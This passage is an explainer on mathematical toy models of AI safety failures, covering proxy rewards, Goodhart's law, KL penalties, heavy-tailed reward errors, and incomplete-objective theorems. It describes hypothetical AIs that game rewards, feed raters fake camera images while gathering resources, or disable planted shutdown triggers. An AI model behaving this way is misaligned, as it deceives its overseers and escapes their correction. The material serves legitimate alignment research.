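# Simplified theoretical models of AI safety problems

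## What a simplified model of an AI failure contains

A simplified theoretical model of an AI safety problem is a small mathematical problem that represents one way an AI system could go wrong. Theoretical computer scientists build these models to turn an informal worry into a statement they can prove or disprove. The worry might be that a system will pursue its score at the expense of what its owner meant the score to measure. The model keeps a few quantities from that situation, makes assumptions about them and leaves out the rest. A theorem about the model applies to every system that meets the assumptions, however the system works inside, but not to systems that violate them.

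Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher who works on mathematical theories of agents, said in an interview with Petillo that mathematics helped her understand why a very capable AI need not care about people. The claim became clear to her once she could write values as a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number) and an agent as the best possible policy for that function. Nothing in those definitions ties the function to human interests. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, cites entropy as a precedent, because a formula for that intuitive idea made information theory far more tractable. The institute suspects that some intuitive ideas in AI security would benefit from being formalized in the same way. It hopes to learn under what conditions a safety method works, when no method can work, and how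 large the remaining error is.

### The parts to fix

The first step in building a simplified model of an AI failure is to decide who acts. The parties are usually an AI system and a person who trains or checks it, and sometimes a second AI system. The next step is to decide what each party knows and how much computation it can use. The model tends to be interesting only if these differ between the parties. For instance, UK AISI frames the oversight of advanced systems as a game between a trusted verifier with little computing power and an untrusted prover with much more.

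The next component is the adversary, which in this literature is a way of handling whatever the model leaves open. The theorem has to hold even if every open choice is made in the most damaging way. The adversary need not represent a person or an AI system. How much it may choose (the inputs, the errors in the score, the order of events) largely determines how strong the theorem is. Suppose a proof shows that a system behaves well in all but a small fraction ε of cases. Standard learning theory, as UK AISI points out, treats those failures as random draws from the data, whereas the worst case for safety is a capable model that controls where the failures fall. The same ε is more dangerous in the second case.

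Last, the builder chooses a quantity to bound, such as a loss, the probability of disaster or the number of questions a human is asked. Each of these choices can affect the model's conclusions, so UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* encourages work on how well safety proposals hold up when the modelling assumptions change.

### A cleaning robot

For example, a robot's owner might reward it for each item of visible dirt it removes. This is the proxy reward, R, the measurable score that the system optimises. The true utility, V, is what the owner actually wants, and the robot does not see it directly. Here V is the number of items that leave the room for good, minus any that the robot adds. In each shift, the robot takes one of the actions in the table, where the numbers are only illustrative.

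| What the robot does in a shift | Chance before training | R | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeps up 10 items and bins them | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| Pushes 15 items under the rug | 0.09 | 15 | 0 |
| Tips 50 items out of the bin and picks 40 back up | 0.01 | 40 | −10 |

A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives each possible output y a probability:

π(y) = the probability that the system produces y.

The second column is the base policy, π₀, which is the robot's behaviour before anyone optimises it for R. On average it earns R = 10.75 and delivers V = 8.9 per shift. If training maximises R, the robot tips out the bin every time, earns R = 40, and leaves the floor dirtier than it found it. The three-row table illustrates Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises the measure.

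A natural remedy is to keep the trained robot close to the untrained one, and that requires a definition of "close". The *density ratio* compares the two policies on a single output:

density ratio of y = π(y) / π₀(y).

The *KL divergence* averages the logarithm of that ratio over everything the new policy does, in units called nats:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)].

For the robot that always tips out the bin, the density ratio of that trick is 100 and the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

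With these definitions the worry becomes a problem with an answer. Suppose that the designer caps the density ratio at some number C between 1 and 10, for every output. The robot can then use the rug with probability at most 0.09C and the bin trick with probability at most 0.01C. Compared with sweeping, the rug costs the owner 10 units of V and the bin trick costs 20, so the total cost is at most 0.9C + 0.2C, and

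average V ≥ 10 − 1.1C.

The bound is exact because both tricks yield more R than sweeping, so a robot that maximises R under the cap will use each as often as the cap allows. At C = 2, the owner still gets V = 7.8. At C = 10, the robot never sweeps and V falls to −1.

A cap on KL divergence protects less evenly, because it limits only an average. The pay-maximising robot at C = 2 is about 0.044 nats from the base policy. Another robot could sweep with probability 0.86, use the rug with probability 0.09 and tip out the bin with probability 0.05. It is slightly closer to the base policy, at 0.041 nats, but it tips out the bin, the worst trick, five times as often as the base policy does. Both guarantees also depend on the second column of the table being accurate. If the designer is wrong about how often the untrained robot tips out the bin, the proof does not apply to the real robot.

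### Time, hard cases and computing power

The robot so far works one shift with a fixed policy. If it learns as it goes, the usual quantity is *regret*, the value it forgoes over T shifts compared with a chosen policy π*:

Regret(T) = Σ [V(π*) − V(πₜ)], summed over shifts t = 1 to T.

Let π* be the policy that always sweeps. A robot that tips out the bin for 15 shifts and then always sweeps has a total regret of 300. Over a thousand shifts, that averages 0.3 per shift, and the average approaches zero as the number of shifts grows. The robot has learned well by this measure, but a small average can include one disastrous shift. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* says that online training, in which a system keeps learning from the situations it meets, bounds average regret but still allows single errors. In medicine or automated AI research, a single error may cause all the harm.

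A similar gap separates the *average case* from the *worst case*. Write θ for the room and L(θ) for the value lost there:

average case = E[L(θ)] over a distribution of rooms; worst case = max L(θ) over all rooms.

Suppose 99 of 100 rooms have no rug and a locked bin, so sweeping is the only way to earn. The pay-maximising robot loses nothing in those rooms and 20 in the remaining one. Its average loss is 0.2, but its worst-case loss is 20, which is what it loses if an adversary picks the room.

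Some losses no robot can avoid, and a *lower bound* is a proof of that. In symbols, for algorithms A,

min over A of max over θ of L(A, θ) ≥ some number.

The robot faces two chutes. One leads to the bin, which makes a shift's work worth 10 to the owner, and the other leads to the cavity behind the wall, which makes it worth nothing. Dirt sent down either chute disappears from the camera's view and earns the same reward, so the robot cannot tell which chute is which. Let p be the probability that it uses the left chute. The expected loss is 10(1 − p) if the left chute leads to the bin and 10p if the right one does. The two losses sum to 10, so at least one is 5 or more. Neither practice nor a faster processor helps, because neither gives the robot evidence about where the chutes lead. It needs a new source of information, such as an owner who is willing to look behind the wall.

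Computing power matters when the information is there but takes too long to extract. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if, on an input of size n,

number of steps ≤ c·nᵏ, for fixed c and k.

Theorists use this as their working definition of "feasible". An owner who wants to check every plan of 60 moves, with two options at each move, faces 2⁶⁰ plans, or some 36 years of work at a billion plans a second. To show that no clever shortcut exists, theorists mostly rely on a *reduction*, a fast translation f of problem A into problem B such that

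x is a yes-case of A if and only if f(x) is a yes-case of B.

If problem A can be quickly translated into problem B, a fast method for B would give a fast method for A, so if A is hard, B is hard too. Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment*, the text of a talk he gave to a UK AISI workshop in October 2025, cites the result that it is NP-hard to decide whether any input makes a given neural network output 1. This means the problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. One way to show this is to translate a logical formula with yes-or-no variables into a network that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. The translation is quick, so a fast test for networks would also show whether a formula can be made true, and nobody knows a fast method for that. Suppose the network controls a robot, its inputs are rooms, and an output of 1 means "tip out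 the bin". The owner should not expect a fast way to check, for every possible robot, whether some room would make it tip out the bin. A particular robot may still be easy to check, because NP-hardness is a claim about the worst case.

### Why work this way

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who spent two years on leave at OpenAI, now runs a group on theory and alignment at the University of Texas at Austin. He describes the field's progress as "almost entirely empirical", with researchers trying things, seeing what works and publishing bar charts. The fear, he says, is that ideas with only this support will stop working when it counts, against a superintelligence. Jeremy Gillen, who works on the theory of agents, argues in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that most engineers can reason precisely about situations they have not yet seen and design for them, but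 that AI engineers lack this basic ability.

Resolution, the theory-focused nonprofit that Gillen's team has joined, wants confidence that a superintelligent system will be safe before anyone trains it. This could come from an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour once certain parameters, such as training time and the amount of data, are large enough. Such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to change that. It plans to assume certain things about training, prove the guarantee under those assumptions, and then bring practice as close to them as it can. It concedes that its theories and proofs will be "toy", so experiments could still add confidence even after a formal proof.

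Other researchers think empirical work will be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, as saying that developers can improve their safeguards step by step with each model. It also reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative work; he expects people to be able to fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. This argument is good if failures happen early, are noticed, and can still be fixed. It is weak for failures that stay hidden during testing, where the case for theory is strongest. Theory takes time, though, and Gillen himself thinks his team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon.

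According to Aaronson, theory can offer a set of separate problems but no system. His best-known contribution is a watermark for text. A language model computes probabilities for the next word and then picks a word at random according to them. His scheme leaves the probabilities alone and replaces some of the randomness with the output of a pseudorandom function, which looks random to anyone without the key. Someone with the key can later detect a statistical trace in the text, and the quality of the writing does not suffer. OpenAI never deployed the scheme, though Google DeepMind has put something very similar into Gemini. A student can defeat it by asking for an essay in French and running the answer through a translation program. Improving on the scheme would require a definition of what it means to watermark the ideas in a text rather than its words, which does not yet exist.

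Aaronson finds the same lack of a definition in hidden shutdown commands. Work by Goldwasser and colleagues from 2022 argues that, for certain kinds of model, one can plant a trigger that nobody could find in a feasible time, although other researchers have since raised technical problems with the paper. Even if a model cannot find the trigger, it could still disable it by wrapping itself in code that intercepts anything resembling a shutdown command. Aaronson asks how one would define a backdoor that the model cannot remove, or can remove only by losing more capability than it would accept.

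Researchers who study the insides of trained networks want to know how much it helps to have the whole training history in addition to the finished weights, and whether a short summary of that history would help as much. Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center turned this into a mathematical question with no AI in it. Let x be a long string (the data and randomness of training), and let f(x) be a much shorter string (the trained model) that is easy to compute from x. Is there always an easily computed summary g(x), about as short as f(x), that lets one efficiently compute every property of the model that can be efficiently computed from x? Aaronson proposed a possible counterexample from cryptography, in which f(x) is bˣ modulo N and N is the product of two large primes. Someone who has x can also compute cˣ modulo N for other bases c. A short summary that preserves this ability exists,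 but nobody knows how to compute one efficiently without the factors of N.

The most important definition, of what it means for an AI to do what people want, is also the hardest to write. In 2022, OpenAI's alignment team hoped Aaronson could apply theorems from complexity theory on how a weak verifier can force a powerful and untrustworthy prover to tell the truth. Every such theorem starts from a precise mathematical statement whose truth is in question. Aaronson suggests that perhaps 90% of the problem is writing "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" as such a statement. The cleaning robot example avoids this difficulty only because its V is a column in a table.

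### Christiano's method

Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) describes a way to work on AI alignment before the definitions are settled. Christiano calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists correction. He alternates between proposing a training algorithm that might avoid this and looking for a plausible story in which the algorithm produces an egregiously misaligned AI anyway. He rejects the algorithm if he finds one such story, or one in which the algorithm cannot compete with unsafe alternatives. The story can be unlikely, as long as it is consistent with what he knows about the world.

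Christiano's first example resembles the robot. An AI predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans that people will rate highly. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do, and it finds a plan that secretly gathers resources while feeding the cameras convincing fake images. These images look better to the raters than any real future, so the AI chooses that plan. Christiano then adds AI assistants that point out consequences the raters missed. This proposal fails in a story where the AI's model of the world came from a search too complex to split into pieces the assistants could handle, so nobody can tell what is happening off-screen.

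A third proposal has the AI search only among models of the world that people can understand. Christiano tested it with a story about an AI that simulates everything at the level of atoms, but soon saw that the story was inconsistent, since the computer would have to simulate itself in full detail. The difficulty returns with a model that is merely lower-level than human concepts, or alien to them, so he went back to looking for a better algorithm.

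Christiano argues that work on the worst case can go faster than work on the likely case, because a single failure story is easier to find than an account of how an algorithm behaves in practice, and because simple, extreme examples are allowed. He accepts that this differs from ordinary theory, where a hard case might be a particular graph that one can write down in full, which nobody can do for a story about the world. His precedent is early cryptography, where people told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. When Rohin Shah asked in the discussion how he decides that a story is good enough to reject an algorithm, Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it is not. This standard is easy to meet, so it will rule out some algorithms that would have worked.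 It suits someone who wants no surprises later, but it is a poor guide to which failures to expect first.

Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story, and thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter. Asked separately which parts of theoretical computer science would help most, he put learning theory clearly first. He recommended any design and analysis of algorithms as practice, especially where the definitions are still fuzzy, and singled out cryptography, algorithmic game theory and online algorithms (which must act before they have seen the rest of their input). He now leads the Alignment Research Center. In the introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Rob Wiblin describes the center's work as a theoretical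 backup plan in case today's methods fail completely.

### Money and meetings

Governments and companies have begun to fund this work. The Alignment Project, an international fund run by UK AISI, opened in July 2025 with over £15 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, and its grants cover fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the first 60 grants were awarded on 20 February 2026 and that the fund totals £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Both announcements promised a second round, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

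Members of UK AISI's alignment team helped to found Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. It launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Its first funding was a grant from Coefficient Giving, with $108 million given outright and $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs (Resolution, *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*).

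Academic conferences have also included this work. STOC, the main annual meeting on the theory of computing, held a workshop called *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI* in Salt Lake City on 22–24 June 2026. Its organisers observe that generative AI has advanced largely without the foundations their field developed, and they want to show that cryptography, social choice theory, learning theory and statistics already supply practical tools. EC, the corresponding conference for economics and computation, scheduled a workshop on incentives in alignment for 6 July, with topics ranging from contract design to collusion between algorithms.

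## Optimising an objective that leaves things out

The cleaning robot's reward counted dirt that disappeared from view but left out where it went. Most written objectives have gaps like this, because people can measure only some of the many things they care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when such a gap harms the person who wrote the objective. The only flaw in their proxy reward R is that it omits part of what people value; it has no random errors.

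### The model and its first theorem

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and each number measures one attribute that people value. More of any attribute is better, so V(s) rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay put. Resources are limited, so a state is affordable only if

C(s) ≤ 0,

where the cost C also rises with every attribute. V and C are both continuous. Each attribute has a floor bᵢ, the lowest value it can take.

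The designer gives the machine a proxy R that rises with each of J attributes, where J < L, and does not depend on the rest. From any starting state, the machine moves smoothly through feasible states, pushing R towards the highest value it can reach. The results require no other assumptions about the route, so they do not depend on the optimisation method.

By Theorem 1, if the machine settles in a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. Suppose instead that one were still above its floor. The machine could lower it slightly, which would reduce the cost without changing R, because R does not depend on that attribute. This would leave room under the cost limit to slightly increase an attribute that R does count. The resulting state would have a higher R, so the machine would not have settled in the original one.

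Neth (2026) points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this argument requires R and C to be increasing but puts no condition on V. It therefore also applies when a designer wants one thing but rewards another because the two have usually occurred together. The theorem describes where resources go but does not by itself establish any harm, since people might gladly trade away the attributes that the objective leaves out.

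### Four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. V is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. The designers reward revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being.

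Suppose the platform starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) and no attribute can fall below zero. The machine always uses the whole budget, raising the first two attributes together and lowering the last two together.

| State | R | V | Change in V per extra unit of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 | +0.86 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 | −6 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 | falls without limit |

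At first, the trades gain more than they lose. Cutting diversity from 7 to 6.9 frees enough of the budget to raise revenue from 1 to about 1.55. Past (5, 5, 5, 5), the same kind of trade loses more than it gains, and raising R by the last 0.14 units lowers V by almost 2 units. R rises throughout, so a designer who watches only R can't tell when V has peaked.

By symmetry, V would also end at 14.14 if the designers rewarded any other pair. Whether that is a loss depends on the starting point. A platform that began at (2, 2, 2, 2), with V = 8 and most of its budget unused, would end with a higher V.

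### When loss is certain

Theorem 2 says how bad things can get. Its condition is that for every number v, the set of states with

C(s) ≤ 0 and V(s) ≥ v

is compact. Here that amounts to the set being bounded. If one travels far enough in any direction, the state becomes either unaffordable or worth less than v. The set ignores the floors, which enter separately.

The condition holds if and only if, for any v, however low, any proxy R that omits something, and any attribute R omits, there is a level B such that optimising R eventually pushes V to v or lower if that attribute's floor lies below B. The proof extends the earlier trick. By compactness, one of the states worth at least v has the highest R. Lowering the omitted attribute further frees resources for something R counts, which raises R above that maximum. The machine therefore has to end up in a state worth less than v.

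Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommender as a case of Theorem 2, but it needs a repair first. A sum of squares charges as much for −3 as for 3, so cost does not rise with each attribute below zero. Suppose instead that an attribute at −b refunds b units of the budget (a hostile community, say, might be cheap to run). If both unmentioned attributes can fall to −b, the machine finishes with

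V = 2√(50 + b) − 2b.

This is 14.1 at b = 0, −4.5 at b = 10 and −80 at b = 50. The damage has no limit because each further cut gains the machine less than the one before.

Neth gives a case where compactness fails. Let x + y be at most 5, V = x + 2y and R = y. The machine gains a unit of y for each unit of x it gives up, and the owner benefits from every such trade because y is worth twice as much. If x can fall to −100, y reaches 105 and V reaches 110. If R = x instead, x rises to 105, y falls to −100 and V ends at −95. Without compactness, the guarantee no longer holds for every proxy, but some proxies can still be ruinous.

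The condition tends to hold where returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

(∂V/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

or roughly how much V a little more of the budget would buy if the machine spent it on attribute i. Compactness follows if V and C are each sums of separate terms, every sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows, and the marginal cost of each attribute stays above some positive number.

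Neth objects that compactness is too weak, because the theorem guarantees a loss only if some floor is low enough, and real floors may not be. Neth also objects that it is too strong, because it excludes every V with a worst possible value. One can squash any V into the range from 0 to 1 without changing which states people prefer or how the machine behaves, but doing so destroys compactness.

His replacement, Actual Balance, requires some unmentioned attribute to matter so much that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Theorem 1 then implies a loss. This condition is stricter than necessary. In the recommender, the best state with zero diversity has V = 17.3, which is above the starting 16, so Actual Balance fails, yet the platform ends at 14.1. A loss still follows if every feasible state with *all* the unmentioned attributes at their floors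 is worse than the starting state. This is the most useful form of the result, since it doesn't require infinite losses and a designer can at least try to judge whether it holds.

### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider a machine that keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. If R gives the named attributes the same weights as V, any gain in R is then an equal gain in V. But keeping attributes fixed can limit how much the machine improves V. At (1, 1, 7, 7), the last two attributes, which R leaves out, take up 98 of the 100 units of budget, so the machine cannot raise V above 16. From (1, 1, 5, 5), it could raise V from 12 to 20. This approach also assumes that a machine can avoid disturbing things nobody has listed, which is hard to achieve. Researchers have tried penalising any change to the world as a whole, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this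 to remain difficult to do robustly.

The other remedy lets people inspect the state at regular intervals and keep R, replace it or switch the machine off. This achieves nothing against the worst possible machine, which might wreck the community for a little extra revenue before the first review. The only safe plan would be to switch that machine off immediately. The paper therefore assumes an *efficient* machine, which lowers an attribute that R omits only when it needs the resources for one that R includes.

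If the machine is efficient, people should name the J attributes with the highest sensitivities. Theorem 3 shows that, close to the current state, every gain in R is then also a gain in V. In the recommender, the sensitivity of an attribute is 1/(2sᵢ), so revenue and engagement start at 0.5 and the other two attributes at 0.07. The designers' original choice was therefore right at first, and they can keep it until all four sensitivities become equal at (5, 5, 5, 5), when they should stop.

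The guarantee can stop holding early. At (4, 4, 4, 7.2), V is 19.2 and three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so no choice of two attributes is safe by this rule. Combining the remedies solves this problem. At each review, people name the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds the rest fixed until the next review. One round moves the named attributes from 4 and 7.2 to about 5.8 each and raises V to 19.7. With repeated rounds, V converges to 20.

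All of this requires the machine to move slowly compared with the reviews and to let people intervene. Neth's more basic objection is that finding the sensitivities requires people to measure every attribute and know how V responds to it, but they adopted a proxy because they could not do that. The objection seems right for the full procedure, but it is weaker where people can rank a few attributes by how badly they need more of them.

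### Changing the assumptions

Attributes can complement one another, so that each is worth little without the others. If the recommender's V is the geometric mean (s₁s₂s₃s₄)^¼ instead of the sum, it starts at 2.6, peaks at 5 and ends at zero, because one attribute at zero makes V zero. Leaving attributes out of the objective is more dangerous here than in the original example.

Complementarity in production has the opposite effect. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes the economists' version, in which effort on one task makes effort on another easier. Suppose that revenue can be at most twice diversity, because users leave a monotonous site, and that engagement can be at most twice well-being. More diversity now allows more revenue, so C no longer rises with every attribute and the proof of Theorem 1 fails. The machine stops at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2,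 3.2), where V is 19.0. It preserves as much diversity and well-being as it needs for revenue and engagement. This protection would disappear if the machine found a way to earn revenue without them.

The model fixes the budget, but a capable machine might enlarge it, and this growth can also hide the problem. With the original V and floors at zero, raising the budget from 100 to 128 brings the final V back up to 16, and raising it to 400 brings V to 28.3. At 400 the owner is better off than before, but V is still 29% below what the same resources could have provided. If the unmentioned attributes can fall to −10, the budget must reach 628 to break even. If V is the geometric mean instead, no increase in the budget helps.

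In the table, stopping anywhere between R = 2 and R = 14 leaves the owner better off. A designer could write the stop into R by rewarding the machine for bringing revenue and engagement to 5 and no further. Theorem 1 would not apply, because R would no longer increase forever. But choosing 5 requires knowledge of V. Neth suggests a rougher rule: optimise until things seem to be getting worse, then stop and build a better proxy. This only requires people to notice whether V is rising or falling, though even that may be hard when harm arrives late or V is falling for unrelated reasons.

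### Naming everything is not enough

A proxy can include every attribute that matters and still lead to a bad outcome if it trades them off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies of this kind that rise with each attribute. Optimising one takes the machine to the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. When the set of feasible states is bounded, some such proxy pushes V to η or below, however the machine optimises, exactly when some point on the frontier has V ≤ η.

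For the recommender, the worst frontier point is (10, 0, 0, 0), where V is 10. A proxy that weights revenue at 100 and the other three attributes at 1 each ends close to that point, with V about 10.3, which is worse than the 14.1 from a proxy that left two attributes out. The paper's own example is a restaurant whose AI manager counts both meals served and customer satisfaction, but may still give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

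Cross and colleagues also drop attributes and ask how many mistakes about whole states a proxy can contain. If the world has finitely many states and people regard none as perfect, one mistake can be enough to give a bad state the top score. In a railway junction with four switch settings, R can match V on three and still score the fourth, which causes a crash, highest. For continuous worlds, they construct proxies that agree closely with V almost everywhere but have a narrow spike at the worst state, though they concede that such a proxy is unnatural. Their theorems prove that bad proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one.

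Adding something to an objective can also make it go wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward that gives slight credit for reaching a useful intermediate stage. In its main example, the machine earns the best average reward by staying at that stage, because going on to the real goal commits it to a long stretch with little reward.

### How much a safe objective must contain

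Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measured the missing content in bits. They start from two ignorant machines. One follows a policy chosen with no knowledge of the world or of human wishes, like an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies there. The other understands the world perfectly but maximises a reward chosen without regard to human wishes, and it rearranges everything to suit an arbitrary target. A result is catastrophic if average V falls below a threshold v† set between what these two machines achieve. To stay above it, a fully capable machine needs an R that satisfies

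information in R about V ≥ (1/p) × KL(v† ‖ q).

Here p is the average chance that a capable machine could bring about a chosen outcome, for the outcome where that chance is highest. The number q is the average V from the arbitrary reward plus half a standard deviation, and the KL term compares two coins that land heads with probabilities v† and q. The factor 1/p appears because the machine may be unable to reach any given safe outcome, so R must identify a long list of fallbacks.

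Whether the bound is prohibitive depends on numbers that nobody has measured. With p at one in a million, v† = 0.5 and q = 0.01, it comes to about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is a small dataset. Marklund and colleagues get impossibly large totals by assuming that specifying one safe outcome for a coding agent takes terabytes and that millions or billions of outcomes must be listed. The theorem also treats the values of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes with equal value and argue that the difficulty remains. The weakest step in their argument is the assumption that a whole cluster is no easier to reach than a single outcome in it.

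Their last theorem supports stopping early. They penalise the machine for its KL divergence from the best uninformed policies. If some of those policies are better than others, then for any positive number of bits there is a proxy within that limit and a level of optimisation at which the machine beats the uninformed policies. They call this result Goldilocks' Law, but it does not show how to find that level.

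### Incomplete contracts

Economists know this problem from employment and trade, where a principal relies on an agent with different aims. A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every situation. People leave gaps by mistake, because some terms are hard to enforce, or because thinking of everything takes too much effort. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that a misspecified reward is incomplete in the same way. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that a complete contract for a language model would need the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

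Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and shared norms fill them. A human cleaner whose contract mentions only visible dirt still knows not to tip out the bin. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research on machines that could reproduce the reasoning people use to fill a particular contract's gaps from law and norms. The machine in the model above has no law or norms to draw on. It also lacks the aversion to effort that limits how far a human employee will go to exploit a bonus scheme.

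*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) models reward hacking using the economics of agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. It assumes that the number of quality dimensions grows with the number of combinations of tools an AI can use, while the number of checks grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. If every pair of tools adds one dimension and engineers write ten checks per tool, they can check every dimension at 10 tools, about a fifth at 100 and 2% at 1,000. The paper concludes that reward hacking grows without bound. This requires the unchecked dimensions to keep mattering, and many pairs of tools may never interact in a way anyone cares about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that whether an incomplete specification is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions available.

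Contract theory also suggests that the best reward can differ from the part of V that the designer can measure. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), the designer moves first and chooses a reward by anticipating how the model will respond. The designers of the recommender could do the same by giving less reward for each additional unit of revenue, or none for units beyond 5.

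## When the errors in a reward have heavy tails

A reward that leaves nothing out can still score outputs wrongly. Write

R = V + X,

where X is the error in the score of one output. This describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. Developers collect human judgements of sample answers, train a second network (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. To keep the chatbot near its base policy, they usually maximise

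average R − β KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. They hope that the reward model's errors are small near the base policy.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) notes that Manheim and Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms. The regressional form needs only random error. Outputs with high scores tend to have high X as well as high V, so their V is lower than their scores suggest. If V and X are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviations of 2 and 1, V makes up on average four fifths of any score. This shortfall is harmless because a higher score still means a higher V on average.

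In the extremal form, R and V agree on ordinary outputs but disagree on extreme ones. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of simulated self-driving cars rewarded for the average speed of traffic. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so the highway flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where strong optimisation leads to outputs that the reward model's training data barely covered.

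### A large reward at almost no KL cost

How often X takes extreme values largely decides what strong optimisation does to V. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if

e^(at) × P(X > t) → ∞ as t grows, for every a > 0.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Other distributions, such as the normal and the exponential, are light-tailed. A standard heavy-tailed example is the power law P(R > t) = t⁻² for t ≥ 1. Its mean is 2, and the values above any threshold t average 2t.

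Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty gives little protection against a heavy tail. If R has a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, then for any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some other distribution within the budget has a mean above the target. Such a distribution can be constructed by raising the probability that R exceeds a threshold t to c/t, while keeping the relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged.

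Suppose that R follows the power law and t is one million. The base policy exceeds t with probability q = 10⁻¹², and the new policy does so with probability p = 10⁻⁵. The cost is

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≈ 0.00016 − 0.00001 = 0.00015 nats.

Outputs above the threshold average two million, so the mean of R rises by about 20. A higher threshold makes the same gain cheaper still:

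| Threshold | Chance before | Chance after | KL (nats) | Added to mean R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 0.08 | 20 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00015 | 20 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0000002 | 20 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.00003 | 2,000 |

This works because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the new policy's outputs. In the second row, the new policy makes extreme outputs ten million times more likely, but the natural logarithm of ten million is only about 16, and only one in 100,000 of the new policy's outputs is extreme.

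The trick fails when the tail is light. Kwa and colleagues show that limiting the KL divergence then limits the mean of R, and that the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL limit does. For example, if R is exponential with mean 1, raising the mean by 20 takes a KL divergence of at least 20 − ln 21, or about 17 nats.

The result also applies to language models because a model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. One can therefore reweight whole texts as above and find the next-token probabilities that produce the new distribution. The KL divergence between the two distributions of texts is the sum of the divergences at each token, so the divergence per token is no larger than the total.

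If V is light-tailed, the limit on light-tailed quantities applies to it, so average V returns to its level under the base policy as the KL divergence goes to zero. This happens even if R is arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, although it means only that training fails to improve V. Actual harm would require a further condition, such as V having a heavy lower tail. The same construction applied to −V then yields policies with a terrible average V and almost no KL divergence from the base policy.

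### When the penalty works

Kwa and colleagues also proved a reassuring theorem. If X and V are light-tailed and independent and V has no upper limit, average V grows without limit as β goes to zero. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each π₀(y) by e^(R/β) and rescales. Since R is a sum,

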